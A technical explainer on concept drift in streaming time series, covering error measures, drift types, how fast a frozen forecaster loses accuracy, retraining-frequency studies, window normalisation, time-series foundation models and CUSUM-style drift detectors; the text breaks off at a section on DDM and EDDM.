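# Concept drift in streaming time series: monitoring a fixed forecaster and deciding when to retrain it or switch models

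## What concept drift is in a time series, and the terms needed to discuss it

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a stream of data, so that relations a model learned from earlier data no longer hold. The term comes from machine learning, and most of the research on it concerns classification, where a model assigns each incoming item (an email, a card payment) to a class. Drift also affects forecasting, because a model of electricity demand or shop sales relies on patterns in its training data and loses accuracy once they stop holding. Econometricians call an abrupt change of this kind a structural break. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that this notion overlaps considerably with sudden concept drift.

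### Streams, forecasts and scores

A stream is a sequence of observations that arrive in time order, with no set end. At time t a forecaster has the values up to y(t) and nothing later. It takes the most recent L of them, sometimes together with outside variables such as price or temperature, and returns forecasts of the next H values:

ŷ(t+1), …, ŷ(t+H) = f( y(t−L+1), …, y(t); θ )

Time t is the forecast origin, L is the length of the lookback window, and H is the forecast horizon, the number of steps ahead the model forecasts. The the model's parameters, the values fitted in training, are written θ. An hourly load model with L = 168 and H = 24 uses one week of load to forecast the next day.

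Such a model must be scored in time order, which rules out the random splits common elsewhere in machine learning. The standard procedure on streams is prequential evaluation, which *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes as a loop in which the model predicts, the true value arrives and yields a loss, and only then may the model learn from that observation. Every score therefore comes from data the model has not yet trained on. Forecasting researchers call the same procedure rolling-origin evaluation or time series cross-validation. If nobody refits the model, the observations serve only as inputs to later forecasts.

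The true values may take a while to arrive after a forecast is issued. This wait is the feedback delay, and for a full multi-step forecast it equals the horizon. For example, the last true value for a seven-day forecast issued on a Monday arrives the following Monday.

Gama and colleagues also warn that an average over the whole stream can hide changes in the error. Suppose the absolute errors average 1 for 900 steps and then 3 for the next 100. The overall average is only 1.2, even though the average error has tripled. People therefore often compute the score over a sliding window of recent forecasts, or with weights that decrease with each forecast's age.

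Four error measures recur in the literature. Write e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t) for the error and n for the number of scored forecasts:

- MAE, the mean absolute error, is (1/n) Σ |e(t)|, the average size of a miss in the units of the series.
- MSE, the mean squared error, is (1/n) Σ e(t)², which gives large misses more weight.
- RMSE, the root mean squared error, is √MSE, which brings the MSE back to the original units.
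- sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, is (1/n) Σ 200·|e(t)| / (|y(t)| + |ŷ(t)|), a percentage.

MSE and RMSE favour forecasts of the mean and MAE favours forecasts of the median, so they can rank two models differently when the data are skewed. Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that it penalises underestimates more. With a true value of 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%. sMAPE is also hard to interpret when the level of the series changes. A constant miss of 5 units scores about 10% when the series is near 50 and about 5% when it is near 100, although the forecasts are no better.

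A forecast's error is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation at every step of the horizon (ŷ(t+h) = y(t)). On a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and got an RMSE of 0.96 for the naive forecast, 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest.

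### A change in the relation, or only in the inputs

The formal definition of concept drift uses the joint distribution of inputs and target. Let X be the inputs at a given moment (the lookback window and any outside variables) and y the target, the value to forecast. Drift has occurred between times t and u if

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_u(X, y).

Gama and colleagues use this definition, as do *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). All three works deal mainly with classification, but the definition doesn't require y to be a class.

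The joint distribution factors as P(X, y) = P(y | X) · P(X), and either factor can change. A change in P(y | X), the relation between inputs and target, is called real drift. A change in P(X) while P(y | X) stays the same is called virtual drift.

Suppose a shop sells an average of 200 − 10p units a day at price p, and a model has learned exactly this relation. If the shop raises the price from 5 to 8, the model's forecast falls from 150 to 120. Actual sales fall with it, so the model is still correct and its errors are no larger than before. If the price instead stays at 5 but a new competitor across the street reduces average sales to 130, the model still forecasts 150. Its forecasts are now 20 units too high on average because the relation it learned no longer holds.

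Few real models are correct everywhere, though. If the shop's model is a straight line fitted to prices between 4 and 6, and true demand bends at higher prices, then a price of 8 exposes an error that was in the model from the start. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "expansionary virtual drift" for inputs that move into a region absent from earlier data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also notes that a model's error can change while P(y | X) stays the same. In a forecasting example, Hewamalage and colleagues trained several machine learning models on a rising series without preprocessing, and the forecasts became considerably worse once the series rose beyond the range of the training data.

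In a time series the two kinds of change are hard to separate, because today's target is part of tomorrow's input. If the relation changes, the altered values enter the lookback window at the next step, and the input distribution changes too. But the input distribution can also change while the relation stays fixed. In a random walk, for example, the distribution of recent values keeps changing, but the next value always equals the last value plus noise, so the naive forecast remains the best one available.

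Authors disagree about how much the term "concept drift" should cover. In *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) use it only for changes in the conditional relation and call changes in the marginal distributions "temporal shift". They note that their definition matches only what Gama and colleagues call "real" drift. A method that "handles concept drift" in one paper may therefore address a change that another paper's definition excludes. The broad definition is safe enough for someone who maintains a forecaster, as long as they remember Gama and colleagues' remark that only changes that affect the prediction require adaptation.

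### Sudden, incremental, gradual and recurring drift

Cerqueira and colleagues give each drift a start time and an end time, and call the interval between them its width.

Sudden drift has a width of zero or close to it. Electricity load in France and Italy in spring 2020 is a clear example. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) shows demand dropping first in Italy and then in France as lockdowns closed businesses and kept people at home. The daily profile also changed. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) puts the drop at about 5.6 GW for France and 3.3 GW for Germany.

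Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states. For example, chemical gas sensors age, and substances that settle on the sensing surface alter its response, so the same gas produces a slowly changing signal. Researchers study this drift using recordings from an array of gas sensors in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which span 36 months between January 2008 and February 2011.

Gradual drift has no intermediate states. The old process and the new one coexist for a time, and observations come more and more often from the new one:

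P_t = (1 − f(t)) · P_old + f(t) · P_new, with f rising from 0 to 1.

Webb and colleagues use card payments to illustrate a changeover, though they do not measure it. As customers receive cards with RFID chips, the kinds of fraud these cards permit become more common, until every customer has one. During the changeover, each payment comes from either an old card or a new one. A daily total of fraud losses would combine the two and rise smoothly, so the same changeover can look gradual in the individual records and incremental in the daily series.

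Incremental and gradual drift affect a forecast differently. Suppose a level moves from 100 to 120. Halfway through incremental drift, the values lie near 110. Halfway through gradual drift, about half lie near 100 and half near 120, so a forecast of 110 is right on average but wrong by about 10 every time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same distinction, with the two concepts in gradual drift staying distinct and stationary throughout the transition. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) does too, using one set of equations whose parameters change progressively for incremental drift and two coexisting sets for gradual drift. The terms are less settled. Webb and colleagues call the mixture "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any run of small changes, and they cite papers that make no distinction.

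In recurring drift, the process returns to an earlier state. French electricity load does this every week, when the weekday profile changes to the Saturday profile and later returns. Recurrence can also be irregular, as when load fell temporarily during the 2020 lockdown, an episode the 2024 load study calls a non-persistent structural break. Webb and colleagues define the magnitude of a drift as the distance between the process at the start and at the end of a period, and its path length as the total distance the process covered in between. A fall followed by a full recovery therefore has a magnitude of zero but a long path.

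Many series show several of these shapes at once. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of unemployment data, in which employers' skill requirements change steadily and economic breaks also occur.

### What can change in a series

A simple equation holds most of the things that can drift:

y(t) = c + b·t + s(t) + φ·y(t−1) + β·x(t) + σ·ε(t)

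Here c sets the level, b the trend and s(t) the seasonal pattern. The coefficient φ carries over part of the previous value, β is the effect of an outside variable x, and σ scales the random noise ε.

A change in c moves the whole series up or down. A change in the trend has little effect on forecasts at short horizons and more at longer ones, so long-horizon forecasts lose accuracy first. The seasonal pattern can change while the average stays the same, for instance if the evening peak in electricity use moves by an hour. A change in φ alters how long disturbances last. With φ = 0.8, a deviation of 10 from the usual level shrinks to 8 by the next step, on average, and with φ = 0.3 it shrinks to 3.

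It is easy to monitor the values of outside variables and miss a change in their effect. Nixtla, the company behind the forecasting library MLForecast, gives the example of import tariffs that make a product more expensive and its buyers less responsive to discounts. The discounts may be the same size as before, but their effect, β, has changed.

A change in variance differs from the other kinds of drift because refitting cannot make the point forecasts more accurate. If σ doubles, every error measure gets worse and the prediction intervals are too narrow, but the point forecasts are still centred correctly.

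### Seasonality, trends and outliers

Regular seasonality satisfies the definition of recurring drift, since the distribution of load in January differs from that in July. A forecaster that takes the month and hour as inputs can handle this, because the relation between its inputs and the load is the same every year. Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, leave recurring drift out of their experiments because indicator variables for the season, or sine and cosine terms, deal with it easily. A change in the seasonal pattern itself is drift in the strict sense.

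The same reasoning applies to non-stationarity in general. A series is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of values doesn't depend on when the stretch begins. Trends, seasons and random walks all break this condition, but ordinary models represent all of them, for example by forecasting the change between consecutive values instead of the values themselves. Whether a series "has drift" therefore depends partly on the model. For example, a steady upward trend acts as endless incremental drift only for a model without a trend term.

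An outlier is a single odd value, which Gama and colleagues exclude from concept drift because it calls for no adaptation. However, an outlier and a sudden drift look identical when they arrive. In the noise-free series 10, 10, 14, 10, 10 and 10, 10, 14, 14, 14, the naive forecast misses the third value by 4 both times, so the two cases cannot yet be told apart. One step later, the error is −4 in the first series, because the outlier has become the forecast, and zero in the second. With noise in the data, one further value is rarely enough, and smaller changes take more observations to identify. Cerqueira and colleagues describe a trade-off for drift detectors, which are algorithms that signal when the data seem to have changed. A detector generally becomes more accurate as more data arrive, but waiting for those data lengthens the delay. If the monitor works on complete multi-step forecasts,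 the feedback delay adds to that wait.

Webb and colleagues use the term "blip" for something between an outlier and a lasting change: a short run of observations that, unlike outliers, share a process of their own. Their example is Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after US Thanksgiving, which distorts a shop's hourly sales for one day. How short a run must be to count as a blip depends on the application, and a blip can be identified only after it is over.

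### Frozen parameters, fresh inputs

A fixed forecaster keeps the same parameters after training. It still receives the newest observations, so it can follow some changes without refitting. MLForecast has a function that appends new observations to the stored history, recomputes the lagged values and calendar features, and leaves the learned parameters unchanged. Nixtla calls this incremental learning, which is slightly confusing because elsewhere an incremental update means a small adjustment to the parameters themselves.

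How much change a fixed forecaster can follow depends on its form. The naive forecast has no parameters and catches up with a jump in level after one observation, while a model that always returns the average of its training data never catches up. Exponential smoothing lies in between. Its forecast is a running level ℓ(t) = α·y(t) + (1 − α)·ℓ(t−1), and Liu and colleagues say it adapts reasonably well to shifts because the newest values carry the most weight. With α fixed at 0.3 and no noise, a jump of 10 in the series produces errors of 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on towards zero. But if the quiet day of the week moves from Sunday to Monday, a running level cannot reproduce the new pattern, however much new data it receives.

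### The example series

One artificial series is enough to work through the rest of the subject. It keeps only the constant, the previous value and the noise:

y(t) = c + 0.8·y(t−1) + ε(t)

The noise ε(t) has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent from one step to the next. The long-run mean m satisfies m = c + 0.8·m, so m = 5c. At one moment c rises by 1 and stays there, which raises the long-run mean by 5 (from 10 to 15 if c starts at 2). The coefficient 0.8 and the variance of the noise do not change. The fixed forecaster has learned the correct equation from data before the rise, and it keeps the old value of c afterwards.

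## Measuring how fast a fixed forecaster loses accuracy

### What the shift does to the example forecaster

In the example series, a few lines of algebra give the damage exactly. The frozen model has learned the old long-run mean m and the coefficient 0.8. To forecast h steps ahead, it takes the latest value and shrinks its distance from m by a factor of 0.8 per step:

ŷ(t+h) = m + 0.8^h · (y(t) − m)

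Once c has risen, the series returns to m + d instead of m, where d = 5. The value that arrives h steps later is, on average,

(m + d) + 0.8^h · (y(t) − m − d)

The difference between the two lines is the bias of the forecast:

bias(h) = (1 − 0.8^h) · d

The latest value y(t) cancels out, so the bias is the same at every forecast origin after the change, including the first, when the series has barely started to climb.

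The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the noise that arrives between the origin and the target. For a forecast h steps ahead, that variance is (1 − 0.64^h) / 0.36. One step ahead, the noise variance is 1 and the bias is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the MSE rises from 1 to 2. Ten steps ahead, the noise variance is about 2.7 and the bias is about 4.46, so the MSE rises from about 2.7 to about 22.7.

Forecasts lose more accuracy at long horizons because they depend less on recent data. The newest observation has risen with the series, and a one-step forecast keeps 80% of that observation's distance from the old mean stored in the parameters. A ten-step forecast keeps only 11%, so it stays close to the old mean. Anyone who checks only one-step errors will therefore badly underestimate how much accuracy the long forecasts have lost.

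Prediction intervals lose accuracy in the same way. If the frozen model's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time before the change, they now contain it 83% of the time one step ahead and 23% of the time ten steps ahead.

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry treat shifts of this kind as central to why economic forecasts fail. They argue that a change in the long-run mean produces large errors in one direction, while changes in other coefficients do much less harm as long as the mean stays the same. The example series is consistent with their argument. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and c changes to keep the long-run mean the same, the frozen model's forecasts return to the mean too slowly after a disturbance, but they are too high about as often as they are too low. The outdated coefficient adds only 0.27 to the one-step MSE and about 0.01 to the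 ten-step MSE.

The naive forecast does better after the shift in the mean. It has the same bias as the frozen model when c rises, but its bias then shrinks by a fifth at each step. Once the series has settled, the naive forecast's MSE is back to 1.1 one step ahead and 5.0 ten steps ahead, well below the frozen model's 2 and 22.7. At every horizon, the frozen model has a higher MSE than the naive forecast once d exceeds the standard deviation of the series, a fairly modest shift of 1.67 here.

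### Plotting error against age

Nobody knows d for a real series, so the loss has to come from an experiment on past data. The basic version has four steps:

1. Pick a date, train the model on the data before it, and freeze the parameters.
2. Move the forecast origin forward through the later data. At each origin, feed the model the newest observations and record its error at each horizon separately, together with the model's age (the time since its training data ended).
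3. At the same origins, record the errors of a regularly retrained copy and of the naive forecast. For a seasonal series, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, is a fairer benchmark.
4. Average the errors within bands of age, for example month by month, and plot a curve for each of the three forecasters.

The two extra curves are included because a rising error can have more than one cause. The table gives the MSE on the example series under each of two changes, assuming that the retrained copy has fully learned the new values and that the series has settled.

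| Situation | Horizon | Frozen | Retrained | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| | 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| After c rises by 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| | 10 | 22.7 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| After the noise doubles in size | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| | 10 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 19.8 |

The frozen model's one-step error increases more when the noise doubles than when c rises. But the noise increases the error of all three forecasters by the same factor. Only the rise in c creates a gap in error between the frozen model and the retrained copy, and we define decay as that gap. If both of them get worse while the naive forecast's error stays the same, the retraining schedule is probably too slow for the change, or the form of the model no longer suits the series.

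Testing a model frozen at a single date can't separate the effect of its age from the effect of calendar time. If its training data end in June, the model is always six months old in December, so a December that is hard to forecast can look like ageing. To avoid this, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination of model and dataset in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. For each simulation, they drew a random deployment date and a random age, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and divided its MSE at that age by its MSE at the time of training. They then plotted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of this ratio against age.

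Averaging over many freeze dates can make sudden breaks look like gradual decay. In the example series, the frozen model's error jumps once and then stays level. If such breaks come at random times, an older model is more likely to have passed one, so the average error rises smoothly with model age even though no individual model's error does. The upper percentiles show how large the error is in the unlucky cases.

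The curves are also noisier than you would expect from the number of forecasts. Ten-step errors from neighbouring origins share nine of their ten noise terms, so a hundred consecutive errors contain far less information than a hundred independent ones.

### Retail sales, where decay is slow

Several large studies have found that forecasters need much less maintenance than they usually get. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) questioned the practice of updating a model at every review period. Using two large collections of monthly and daily series, and mainly exponential smoothing models, they compared schemes ranging from a complete rebuild at each review to no updating. Intermediate schemes, which re-estimate some parameters but keep the form of the model, were about as accurate as full updating or more accurate, and required much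 less computation. Popular machine learning methods gave similar results. These findings support lighter updating, but they don't show that a model needs none.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested the extreme case directly. A global model is a single model trained on many series at once. He trained ten of them, five neural networks and five simpler methods such as linear regression and boosted trees, on two sets of retail sales:

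- M5 contains daily sales at ten Walmart stores. Zanotti used 28,298 series and forecast 28 days ahead. The retraining intervals were 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 days, plus no retraining during the 364-day test.
- VN1 contains weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 online retailers. The forecasts reached 13 weeks ahead, and the intervals were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 26 weeks, plus no retraining during the 52-week test.

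For most models, point accuracy hardly changed with the retraining interval. Even after a year without retraining, the loss of accuracy relative to the most frequent schedule stayed under 5%. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, was less steady than the others. The differences between schedules were not statistically significant on M5, but on VN1 periodic retraining did significantly better than weekly retraining.

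Probabilistic forecasts on M5 lost more accuracy. For every model, their error grew steadily as retraining became less frequent, although the loss stayed within about 5 to 6%. Zanotti concludes that retraining every month or two is still enough for them. On VN1, probabilistic forecasts improved at first as the retraining interval lengthened, then began to get worse at around four weeks.

The savings are large by comparison. Retraining half as often roughly halved the computing time, monthly retraining often cut it by 75%, and no retraining cut it by about 90%. For the neural networks on M5, the saving levelled off at about 50%, perhaps because the measured time includes producing the forecasts, which is necessary even without retraining. Zanotti estimates that forecasting daily data costs a retailer the size of Walmart about $750,000 with weekly retraining and almost $250,000 with none.

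The 5% figure is an average over the whole test year, during which a model that nobody retrains is on average only about six months old. If the loss of accuracy grew in a straight line from zero, it would reach about 10% by the end of the year. Unlike a comparison of yearly averages, a plot of error against model age would show this growth.

Zanotti attributes the small losses to stable demand in both datasets, without marked trends or concept drift. He assumes this without testing it and lists it among the study's limitations. The inputs probably also limit the losses, because the simpler models receive recent sales and rolling averages, so their forecasts for a product rise without refitting when it starts selling better.

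A follow-up study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added 2,557 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, which come from fields such as finance and industry. Without retraining, global models again lost less than 5% in point accuracy. By contrast, exponential smoothing models fitted separately to each M5 series grew steadily less accurate as retraining became rarer. Zanotti attributes the difference to what global models learn across series, which makes them less sensitive to changes in any one series. The study also measured how much the forecast for a given day changes from one forecast origin to the next. Less frequent retraining generally made the point forecasts steadier, which helps businesses that use them to order stock.

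### Where decay is marked

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of their 128 combinations of model and dataset. They used four standard models (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets: next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, examination delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 stocks. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes, and all the models were reasonably accurate when new.

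Some models' errors grew slowly, a few stayed flat for years, and others rose sharply after a long period of good performance. On one dataset, the neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate. In some cases the median error barely moved but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened, so the median gave little indication of how unreliable the model had become.

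The 91% measures how often models got worse and gives little indication of how much worse. The measure also compares each model with its own error at training time, so it separates the model's ageing from the series becoming harder to forecast less well than a comparison with a retrained copy would. Random deployment dates average out good and bad seasons, but not a long-term trend. For example, if a share price doubles and its daily percentage moves stay the same size, the squared error of even the naive forecast quadruples.

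Differences in training data and follow-up time help explain the gap between these results and Zanotti's. Vela and colleagues trained on a single year of one dataset and followed models for up to half of the dataset's time range, or about five years for the Basel weather data. Zanotti trained on thousands of series together and followed the models for one year.

The 2020 lockdowns are a much clearer case of failure. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* reports that existing load models performed poorly once the lockdown began, because they relied on calendar and weather information and on relations learned from earlier years. Without recent load among its inputs, such a model cannot reflect the drop in its forecasts. In the bias formula, the coefficient that was 0.8 in the example is in effect zero, so the whole shift becomes bias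 at every horizon, even one step ahead. Versions of the models that kept adjusting to new data had significantly smaller errors over the same weeks, so a good part of the loss came from parameters that no longer fitted.

### Subtracting the mean of the input window

A frozen model can avoid much of this damage if it does not store the level of the series. The usual technique, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), subtracts the mean of the lookback window from each value in it and divides the result by the window's standard deviation. The model forecasts on this normalised scale, and a last step multiplies the forecast by the standard deviation and adds the mean back.

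In the example series, subtracting the mean is enough. Write w̄ for the mean of the last L values. The frozen forecast becomes

ŷ(t+h) = w̄ + 0.8^h · (y(t) − w̄)

The formula no longer contains the old mean m. Once the window contains only values from the new level, the bias is gone without any retraining. Before then, if a share p of the window comes from after the shift, the bias is roughly (1 − p)(1 − 0.8^h)d, so about half of it remains when half the values are new.

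A shorter window fills sooner after a level shift, but it gives a noisier estimate of the mean, which makes forecasts less accurate while the level is stable. During stable periods, this noise adds about 0.2 to the ten-step MSE of 2.7 with a window of 100 values, and about 0.8 with 20 values.

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, give the general result. For any forecaster f that normalises its window this way, multiplying the input by a positive number a and adding b does the same to the forecast:

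f(a·x + b) = a·f(x) + b

If both the window and the values to forecast move up by b, the forecast also moves up by b and the errors stay the same, however large b is. This result applies only once every value in the window has shifted, so it doesn't cover the transition.

It also doesn't cover a change in how values depend on one another. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the window's mean may be correct, but the frozen model still multiplies today's deviation by 0.8. The same problem arises when a seasonal peak moves by an hour or customers stop responding to discounts.

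ShifTS, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to deal with some of these cases. It keeps the normalisation and adds a component for outside variables, built on the idea that some of their patterns have a more lasting relation to the target than others. It works as follows:

1. In training, the method takes each outside variable over both the lookback window and the forecast period, and cuts this stretch into overlapping slices, each as long as the horizon.
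2. It learns a weight for each slice, sets weights below the average to zero, and adds up the remaining slices in proportion to their weights. The slices that survive are supposed to be the ones that help consistently throughout the training data.
3. The future values of the outside variables are unknown when the model is in use, so the model also learns to forecast this weighted sum.
4. A small neural network turns the forecast sum into a correction, which the method adds to the main forecast before undoing the normalisation.

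The experiments show how much each part contributes. The table gives the MSE of Crossformer, a neural forecaster with no normalisation of its own, averaged over four horizons.

| Data | Crossformer alone | With RevIN | With ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly flu-like illness | 3.705 | 0.815 | 0.668 |
| Daily exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Transformer temperature, first dataset | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
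| Transformer temperature, second dataset | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the reduction in error. The extra component cuts the remaining error by 18% on the illness data and by about 1% on exchange rates. On exchange rates, SAN, a more elaborate normalisation method, had an error of 0.415, lower than that of ShifTS, and combining the two reduced it to 0.407. ShifTS also lowered the MSE of iTransformer, a newer model that already normalises its windows, by about 5% to 15%, depending on the dataset.

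Zhao and colleagues found larger gains where the outside variables were more closely related to the target over the forecast period. For a series without outside variables, like the example series, only the normalisation in ShifTS applies. ShifTS learns from the training data which relations are stable, then freezes them. If one of those relations changes for the first time after training, the model cannot detect the change.

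### Foundation models that nobody retrains

A time-series foundation model is a large model that its developer trains once on a huge collection of series from many fields. Users then forecast their own series without fitting the model to them, which is called zero-shot forecasting. A model used this way is a fixed forecaster. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM are two of the best-known foundation models.

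*CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing the size of cloud servers, argues that zero-shot models avoid the maintenance problem because such a model "has no fitted parameters to become stale". None of the parameters come from the user's own series, so they store no old level or seasonal pattern from it. But the model can learn about the series only from the input window, and the forecast suffers if the window lacks the relevant pattern.

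Bishi and colleagues ran frozen copies of Chronos-2 and TimesFM on three road traffic datasets and compared errors between weekdays and weekends, between peak and off-peak hours, and between groups of sensors. In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did no worse under the changed conditions, and often did much better. On weekends in San Diego, however, the mean absolute error was 29% higher than on weekdays for Chronos-2 and 8% higher for TimesFM, though the TimesFM increase is uncertain (95% interval −2% to 20%). A plain historical average had a lower error on those weekends (21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes) than either TimesFM (23.8) or Chronos-2 (26.1).

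Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but by only 2% on Sundays. The length of the input window may explain this. It held 512 values, or 128 hours, so a Saturday forecast was based almost entirely on weekdays, while a Sunday forecast could also use Saturday's data. Bishi and colleagues tried shorter windows, which did not solve the problem, but a window longer than a week would test this explanation better. Their experiments with Graph WaveNet, a traffic model they trained themselves, also suggest that the problem is a lack of weekend examples. Its weekend error was 15.4 when it was trained on a random sample that included weekends, and 29.3 when it was trained on the same amount of data from weekdays only.

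These changes recur within one test period, so they show a weakness of frozen models but not that the models get worse with age. The effect of age is also hard to measure here because developers don't always publish their training data, which may include the test series and so make the model look more accurate than it is. One remedy is to test only on data from after the model's release. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts for Nordic electricity, does this and distinguishes it from a live test, in which the model must issue its forecast before the outcome exists. For an error-by-age curve, the release date can also stand in for the unknown end of the training data, in which case the model's true age is at least the age plotted.

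Live tests began to appear in 2026. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) forecasts activity on the software platform GitHub, such as new issues and code uploads, for 400 popular projects. In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, four foundation models took the top four places among eleven methods, ahead of seasonal naive forecasts and statistical models such as exponential smoothing. This is good evidence that their accuracy does not depend on having seen the test data. The results cannot yet be used to measure decay, because the daily and weekly forecasts had been running for less than six weeks and the hourly ones for four days.

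Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of data in *LiveHouse-TS*, with ten live sources that include weather, river levels and market prices. They scored eight frozen foundation models and four classical methods over about a month in mid-2026. TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the best point accuracy. Moirai-2.0, another foundation model, had the best probabilistic accuracy. On that measure, TimesFM and Chronos-2 scored close to the classical methods, although both rank near the top on the usual fixed benchmarks.

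Wen and colleagues attribute this reversal largely to drift, because the models with the best probabilistic scores also tended to have scores that varied less from day to day. This is weak evidence, since a model's daily score can also vary because some days are harder to forecast, and models with larger errors tend to have more variable errors. Chronos-2 and TimesFM were also among the models that ranked first on the same probabilistic measure in different weeks of July, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting weakness under drift. Neither live benchmark plots error against model age or includes a regularly retrained copy of a foundation model, so how fast these models lose accuracy is still unknown.

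## How drift detectors work

A plot of error against age shows how accuracy decayed in past data. Drift detectors are meant to catch a loss of accuracy soon after it begins. Most take in one number at a time, usually the latest forecast error, update a few stored quantities and raise an alarm when one of them passes a threshold. They differ mainly in what they compare the newest errors with, and this largely determines which kinds of drift they miss.

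In the example series, the rise in c moves the mean of the frozen model's one-step errors from 0 to 1 and leaves their standard deviation at 1. These errors are independent, which makes thresholds easier to set than for most real forecasters. Unless stated otherwise, the detection delays below refer to this change. They are approximate because noise can make an alarm earlier or later. The detectors are also not all set to the same false alarm rate, so a shorter delay does not by itself make a detector better.

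### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. Older control charts judged each measurement on its own. As lecture slides from the University of the Aegean point out, that works for large, abrupt shifts but wastes the information in recent history. CUSUM keeps this information in a single stored number:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k)

Here e(t) is the latest error and k is an allowance, usually half the size of the shift the user wants to detect. The sum climbs only while errors average more than k, and it resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The detector raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold h. *One-Sided CUSUM Charts*, from the statistics software company JMP, calls h the decision interval.

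The table shows the sum at each step of one possible run of errors in the example series, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Step 1 is the first error after the change.

| Step | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

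The alarm comes at step 9. After the change the sum gains 0.5 a step on average, so it typically passes 5 after about ten steps. None of the errors in the table would look alarming alone. The step after the sum was last zero also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. Here the estimate is one step too early, which is close enough for choosing the data to retrain on.

This sum reacts only to forecasts that are too low. A second sum, with −e(t) in place of e(t), detects forecasts that are too high. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also uses two sums, of standardised deviations. JMP describes a "head start", in which the sum begins above zero. This is useful after a retraining that may not have worked. If the error was already present when monitoring began, a head start of 2.5 would roughly halve the delay in the example.

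CUSUM is slow to detect shifts smaller than the one it was set up for. If the mean error rises to only 0.3, the sum tends to fall by 0.2 a step, so an alarm takes about 100 steps instead of ten. CUSUM detects slow drift fairly well because its target stays at zero. If the mean error grows by 0.01 a step, the sum starts to climb after about 50 steps and passes 5 after about 80.

CUSUM is less reliable when a change leaves the mean error at zero. If the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the long-run mean stays the same, the errors tend to alternate in sign and largely cancel in the sum, so an alarm is even less likely than before the change. If the noise doubles instead, the sum swings more widely and passes the threshold of 5 within about 30 steps on average, so an alarm doesn't prove that the mean error has moved. Refitting would not help in that case.

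The Page-Hinkley detector is for cases where nobody knows the normal mean of the errors. It replaces the fixed target of zero with ē(t), the average of all the errors since monitoring began:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − ē(t) − k)

Many descriptions use an equivalent form, in which the detector adds up e(t) − ē(t) − k without the floor at zero and compares the total with its lowest value so far. The detector has to store the average and the number of errors as well as the sum.

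The running average also includes errors from after the change. If the change follows 1,000 stable errors, the average barely moves in ten steps, and the delay is about the same as for CUSUM. If it follows only 20, the average rises to 0.5 in twenty steps, and the sum stops growing after gaining only about 3.6, so it never reaches 5 unless noise raises it further. Slow drift can go undetected in the same way, especially if it begins soon after a restart.

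### DDM and EDDM, which count mistakes

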